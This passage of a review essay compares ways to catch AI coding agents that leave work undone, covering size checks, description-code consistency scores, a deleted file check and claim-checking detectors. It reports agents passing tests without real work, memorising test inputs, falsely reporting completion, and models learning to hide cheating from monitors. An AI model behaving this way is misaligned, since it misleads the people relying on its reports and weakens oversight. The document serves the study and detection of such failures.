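To apply the idea to a whole trajectory, a team would have to cut the text and also restore the files and tools as they were at each cut, or else save the code after every step and run the tests on each version to see when they first passed. An agent that fixed a bug in its third step and spent the next thirty checking the fix would then look like it had cheated. The team would also need to distinguish checking from filler, which is much harder than finding when the tests first passed.

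Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training to discourage cheating would instead teach models to evade the measure, by cheating in ways that earn the reward only once the full reasoning is in place. They base this on earlier work in which models under pressure from a reasoning monitor learned to hide what they were doing, but they did not test this with TRACE.

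## Size checks in use, compared with tests of behaviour

No published study appears to have estimated the size of agents' tasks in advance and then counted how many unfinished tasks the estimates would catch. The closest evidence compares agents' patches with known solutions. Shayanfar and colleagues grouped runs by the ratio of lines changed by the agent to lines changed in the reference solution, then measured its association with passing the tests using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Across six configurations, V ranged from 0.10 to 0.33 for lines and from 0.23 to 0.38 for files.

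These associations are fairly weak, even though they rely on a reference solution, which is a far better guide to a task's size than an estimate made from the ticket. But they don't settle whether a size check would work, because V also reflects oversized patches, and many of the failed runs were probably honest attempts. An agent that tries hard and fails can still write a lot of code. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a framework for tensor calculations, failed patches were larger than successful ones for every agent except Claude 4.6. Codex 5.3's median patch was 758 lines when it failed and 485 when it succeeded, although the tasks it failed may also have needed more code.

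### Comparing descriptions with code

The nearest large study of a working detector covers 23,247 pull requests from five agents. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for descriptions that did not match the code. They gave each pull request a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

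The scope component compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type component checks whether the agent changed the kinds of files it mentions, such as tests. The task-type component checks whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. File types have the largest weight because Gong and colleagues considered them the most concrete evidence. A pull request with a score below 0.61 counts as inconsistent.

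Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to validate the score. Precision, the share of flags that were right, was 0.742, and recall, the share of inconsistent pull requests that the score caught, was 0.548. These figures imply that 42 of the 600 were clearly inconsistent and that the score flagged 31, of which 23 were right. With so few cases, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. Recall is probably lower across the whole collection, because the researchers drew the sample evenly from different ranges of the score, which underrepresents the high-scoring pull requests where missed cases would be.

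The score flagged 406 of the 23,247 pull requests, or 1.7%. Gong and colleagues then classified 432 pull requests that they had labelled as partly or wholly inconsistent. The most common fault, found in 45.4% of these, was that the description claimed a change the code didn't contain. These phantom changes, as they call them, are the kind of undone work a size check is meant to find. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, so the agent had done more than it reported.

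The paper doesn't show how much the size component contributed, because its accuracy figures are for the combined score and the results for separate components are in an online supplement. Under the formula, size could never raise a flag by itself. If the description's length is completely out of proportion to the code but the other two components are perfect, the score is 0.7, which passes, while a complete mismatch in file types alone gives 0.6, which fails.

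Unlike an expected-effort prior, the size component also compares the code with the agent's own description of it. A stub with a one-line description would look consistent, while a large change described concisely might not, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. However, GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and maintainers accepted 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for flagged requests and 83% for the rest. The warning signs that Gong and colleagues list for reviewers include empty diffs and descriptions that only announce the start of work, so some of Copilot's flagged requests may have been drafts that someone closed before the agent finished.

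### A file check that lasted half a year

Codens, a system for running coding agents, used a check based on the ticket instead of the agent's description. In *I shipped a regex to catch AI agents*, its developer Takayuki Kawazoe describes an agent that committed a test file without the code it was meant to test. The agent reported success and the automated checks passed, but someone noticed the omission before merging. Kawazoe then wrote a check that extracted file names from each ticket and rejected the agent's work if its diff didn't touch all of them. Like a size check, this compared the result with an expectation drawn from the task, though it measured scope rather than size.

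The check soon caught a real omission, where the ticket named a source file and the agent had created only the test. Then the problems began:

- About half of the tickets named no files. They described an outcome, such as making a sluggish button respond faster, so the check had to skip them.
- Some tickets named files only as background. Kawazoe told the check to ignore sections with headings such as "References" and "Notes", in English and Japanese, but engineers kept using new headings.
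- When the list of changed files was unavailable, the check searched the agent's output for file names. Long outputs were cut off, sometimes in the middle of a name.
- Some tasks were already done. In these cases the agent correctly changed nothing, but its investigation could run a package installer that rewrote a lockfile, which records the exact versions of outside libraries. The system committed the lockfile, and the check then rejected the work because the file named in the ticket hadn't changed.

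After half a year of patches, Kawazoe deleted the check in a commit that removed 742 lines, along with about 280 tests.

An expected size would avoid some of these problems. It doesn't depend on file names, and a language model estimating the work would usually treat a file under "Background" as reference only. But a task that is already done would still look undone, as it did under CleverAgents' three-line rule. A rewritten lockfile could also make an empty result look substantial, unless the count excluded generated files.

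Kawazoe argues more broadly that checks like this are redundant. Each Codens ticket can include verification commands, which run tests and other programs to check whether the task is done. If the agent writes a test but not the feature, the test should fail. If it changes a function but not the code that calls it, a type checker should report the mismatch. A failed command also gives the agent an error message to work from. Kawazoe concludes that a team with such tests gains only false confidence and false alarms from a quicker check run before them. For tickets without verification commands, Kawazoe's remedy is to require some.

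This is a strong argument against the way Codens used its check. A rejection sent the run straight to a failure notice, before the tests could show that the work was sound. But Kawazoe's account casts some doubt on the claim that tests catch everything the file check caught. The original omission passed the automated checks, and Kawazoe writes that without the file check, the first run it caught would have looked successful. Requiring verification commands also doesn't ensure that they are good. A command that confirms an application still starts is much easier to write than one that confirms a button no longer feels sluggish.

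### When the tests pass without the work

The data-table experiment by Ma and colleagues used a much more thorough set of tests, 222 in total. Agents rebuilt a table from the web framework React as a library for another framework, Angular. There were 18 runs, three for each combination of two models and three sets of instructions. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests and see which ones failed, but not read the test code. In half of those 12, the instructions also said to treat the tests as an aid instead of the goal.

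Without the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. One agent that had the tests never ran them, and its library passed 161. The other 11 runs with tests passed 221 or 222. But in seven of them, the demonstration application handled at least one of four important features itself, and the library either lacked that feature or had an unused version of it. In several of these runs, the agent still described the library as complete in its final message.

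A size check would probably have missed most of these cases. The original React table has about 5,800 lines. In the worst run, the agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. If the team expected 5,800 lines with a log-scale spread of 1.27, it would expect about 17% of honest solutions to be that small or smaller. In another run, the library had 727 lines and could display the table but not sort it, select rows or resize columns. That size is almost exactly at the 5% limit, and counting the demonstration's code would make the work look more complete. The expected size is also uncertain, because an honest Angular version might be shorter than the React one.

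In the other five runs, the demonstration duplicated at least one feature that the library had its own code for, which made the output larger. Measuring effort would not have helped either. Claude Opus 4.7 took 17 to 27 minutes without the tests. With them, it took 65 to 221 minutes because it kept running them and fixing failures.

A simple scope check would have worked better on the worst run, since the task required a library and there was no library folder. For the unused libraries, the most convincing check was the researchers' own, which was to disable parts of the library. That is still a test of behaviour, but it tests what the user asked for. Ma and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that passing tests is not enough, but they give only weak support for checking size.

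Fake solutions can also be large. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2,900-line "compiler" that worked by memorising the test inputs. Many patches that pass incomplete tests are wrong rather than fake, and their size may be ordinary. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit of 877 patches that passed their tests on SWE-bench Verified. When the auditors ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches failed. Automatically generated tests showed suspicious differences from the reference solution in 260, but these tests were hard to interpret. The auditors examined 77 suspicious patches by hand, judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

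An agent can write good code that passes the tests but deliver it to the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to update an existing pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported that it was done. But it had pushed to a branch in a different repository, so the pull request hadn't changed. Counting the new lines in that pull request would have given zero and exposed the mistake. This is the clearest case here where a size check would have caught something the tests missed, and the only estimate it needs is that the pull request should change at all.

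### Checking the agent's claims

Yang and colleagues propose comparing each claim in an agent's report with the record of what the agent did, which is more direct than measuring size. They annotated 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. An earlier study that also used SWE-chat sessions found a much lower rate of severe overselling, 1.8%, mainly because Yang and colleagues counted any false or unsupported claim, including a wrong count of files or a mistaken technical explanation.

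FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra to identify the claims in a report and look for evidence in the trajectory. On 2,356 claims, it had a precision of 90.93% and a recall of 86.98%. The same model, given only a short prompt to find unfaithful claims, reached 78.75% precision and 59.71% recall. In one case, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected this difference, which the simpler prompt missed and no plausible size estimate would reveal.

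This accuracy partly reflects how common unfaithful claims were. The published figures imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful and that FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.2% of the faithful ones. If only 2% of claims were unfaithful, 44% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. The method also needs the trajectory and a capable model to read it, while a size check needs only the diff. Because FaithDetector evaluates the agent's claims, it could miss an agent that omits part of a task without mentioning it.

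Checking agents' claims is useful even where tests exist. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found false claims of completion from all five models it examined, including in runs that received full marks.

### Blocking, triage and monitoring

Kawazoe's check failed partly because it blocked the agent's work whenever it raised a flag. The same flag could instead move a result up a review queue, start extra tests, or contribute to statistics about many results. The acceptable error rate differs greatly between these uses. The rates below are rough inferences that assume 2% of results are undone.

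| Use of a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Share of honest work it can reasonably flag |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a result | Correct work is stopped or redone | About 0.1% |
| Ordering a review queue | Someone reviews a result earlier than necessary | 5% to 15% |
| Triggering further tests | Computing time | 20% or more |
| Monitoring many results | Very little | Almost any share, if it stays constant |

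Suppose a team wants nine out of ten blocked results to be work that wasn't done, and its check catches half of all such cases. The check must then flag no more than about one honest result in 900. A team with only 200 verified tasks can't establish that its check is that accurate, so a statistical estimate of size is a poor reason to block anything.

A minimum stated in the task can justify blocking an agent from finishing early. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a spreadsheet task in which an agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences. When the agent claimed to be finished after eight, a separate auditing step rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were filled in. Even with a stated minimum, agents need a way to show that less work was necessary.

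For a review queue, it matters more whether undone work tends to rank near the top than whether each flag is right. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, shows how the trade-off can look with real data. Advani trained a simple text classifier to recognise when customer-service agents falsely claimed success, which happened in about 7% of the cases in the test:

| Share of results sent for review | False successes caught | Flags that were right |
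|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

At the 20% setting, the classifier flagged about 15% of honest results. That may be acceptable if a review takes a few minutes, but Advani warns against letting the classifier act without human review. The classifier still did much better than the best language model judge, which caught only 13% of false successes when reviewers looked at 10% of the results. In a second set of tasks, the judges seemed to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success, so padding might mislead both the judges and a size check.

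Ordinary methods for sorting pull requests could make small fakes harder to find. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used size, file types and other features to predict which of 33,707 pull requests from agents would attract the most reviews and comments. The top 20% of its ranking contained 69% of these. But the ranking mainly places large changes near the top, and it missed some small, safe-looking pull requests that stalled after the agent received feedback. A stub would probably rank near the bottom. It would rank higher if results were sorted by how far they fall below their expected size, so a team might want a separate queue for unusually small results.

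Dao and colleagues also show why the expectation has to be specific to the repository. Total size alone ranked a pull request that took more review effort above one that took less 93% of the time when they tested on later pull requests, but only 65% of the time on repositories that the model hadn't seen. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) gives a more pessimistic assessment of how well review effort can be predicted, since it also depends on things like the reviewers' availability and the project's urgency.

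A size check is probably best used to trigger more tests. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 results are undone, and a loose flag catches 16 of them along with 196 genuine ones. Only 8% of the flags are right, which is too low for blocking results. But if a slower test then catches 90% of the flagged undone results and wrongly fails 2% of the genuine ones, about 18 results remain for a person to review, and 14 of them are undone. The slower test runs on 212 results instead of 1,000. It could check the agent's claims, as FaithDetector does, or disable parts of the new code and rerun the tests. This reverses the order that Kawazoe criticised, because the size check adds tests instead of replacing them. The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. The four undone results that the flag misses never get the slower test.

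A size check can make more errors and still be useful when monitoring a whole population of results than in any other use, because nobody acts on any single flag. If a check flags 60% of undone work and 5% of honest work, it will flag about 61 of 1,000 results when 2% are undone, and about 83 when 6% are. A team that knows its usual rate accurately could notice this increase. But a new model that writes shorter code could also produce 83 flags by raising the false-positive rate from 5% to about 7%, with no change in how much work is undone. The team would have to inspect a random sample of results to tell which had happened.

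Gong and colleagues used their score in this way when they compared agents. It flagged 8.7% of Copilot's pull requests and 0.4% of those from Devin, another coding agent. Errors in individual flags are unlikely to explain a gap that large, but agents' publicly visible drafts might explain some of it. Kawazoe, too, kept part of the deleted system for diagnosis. Agents in Codens still give their own account of which files they changed. Kawazoe uses it to investigate surprising runs, but it no longer determines whether a run succeeds.
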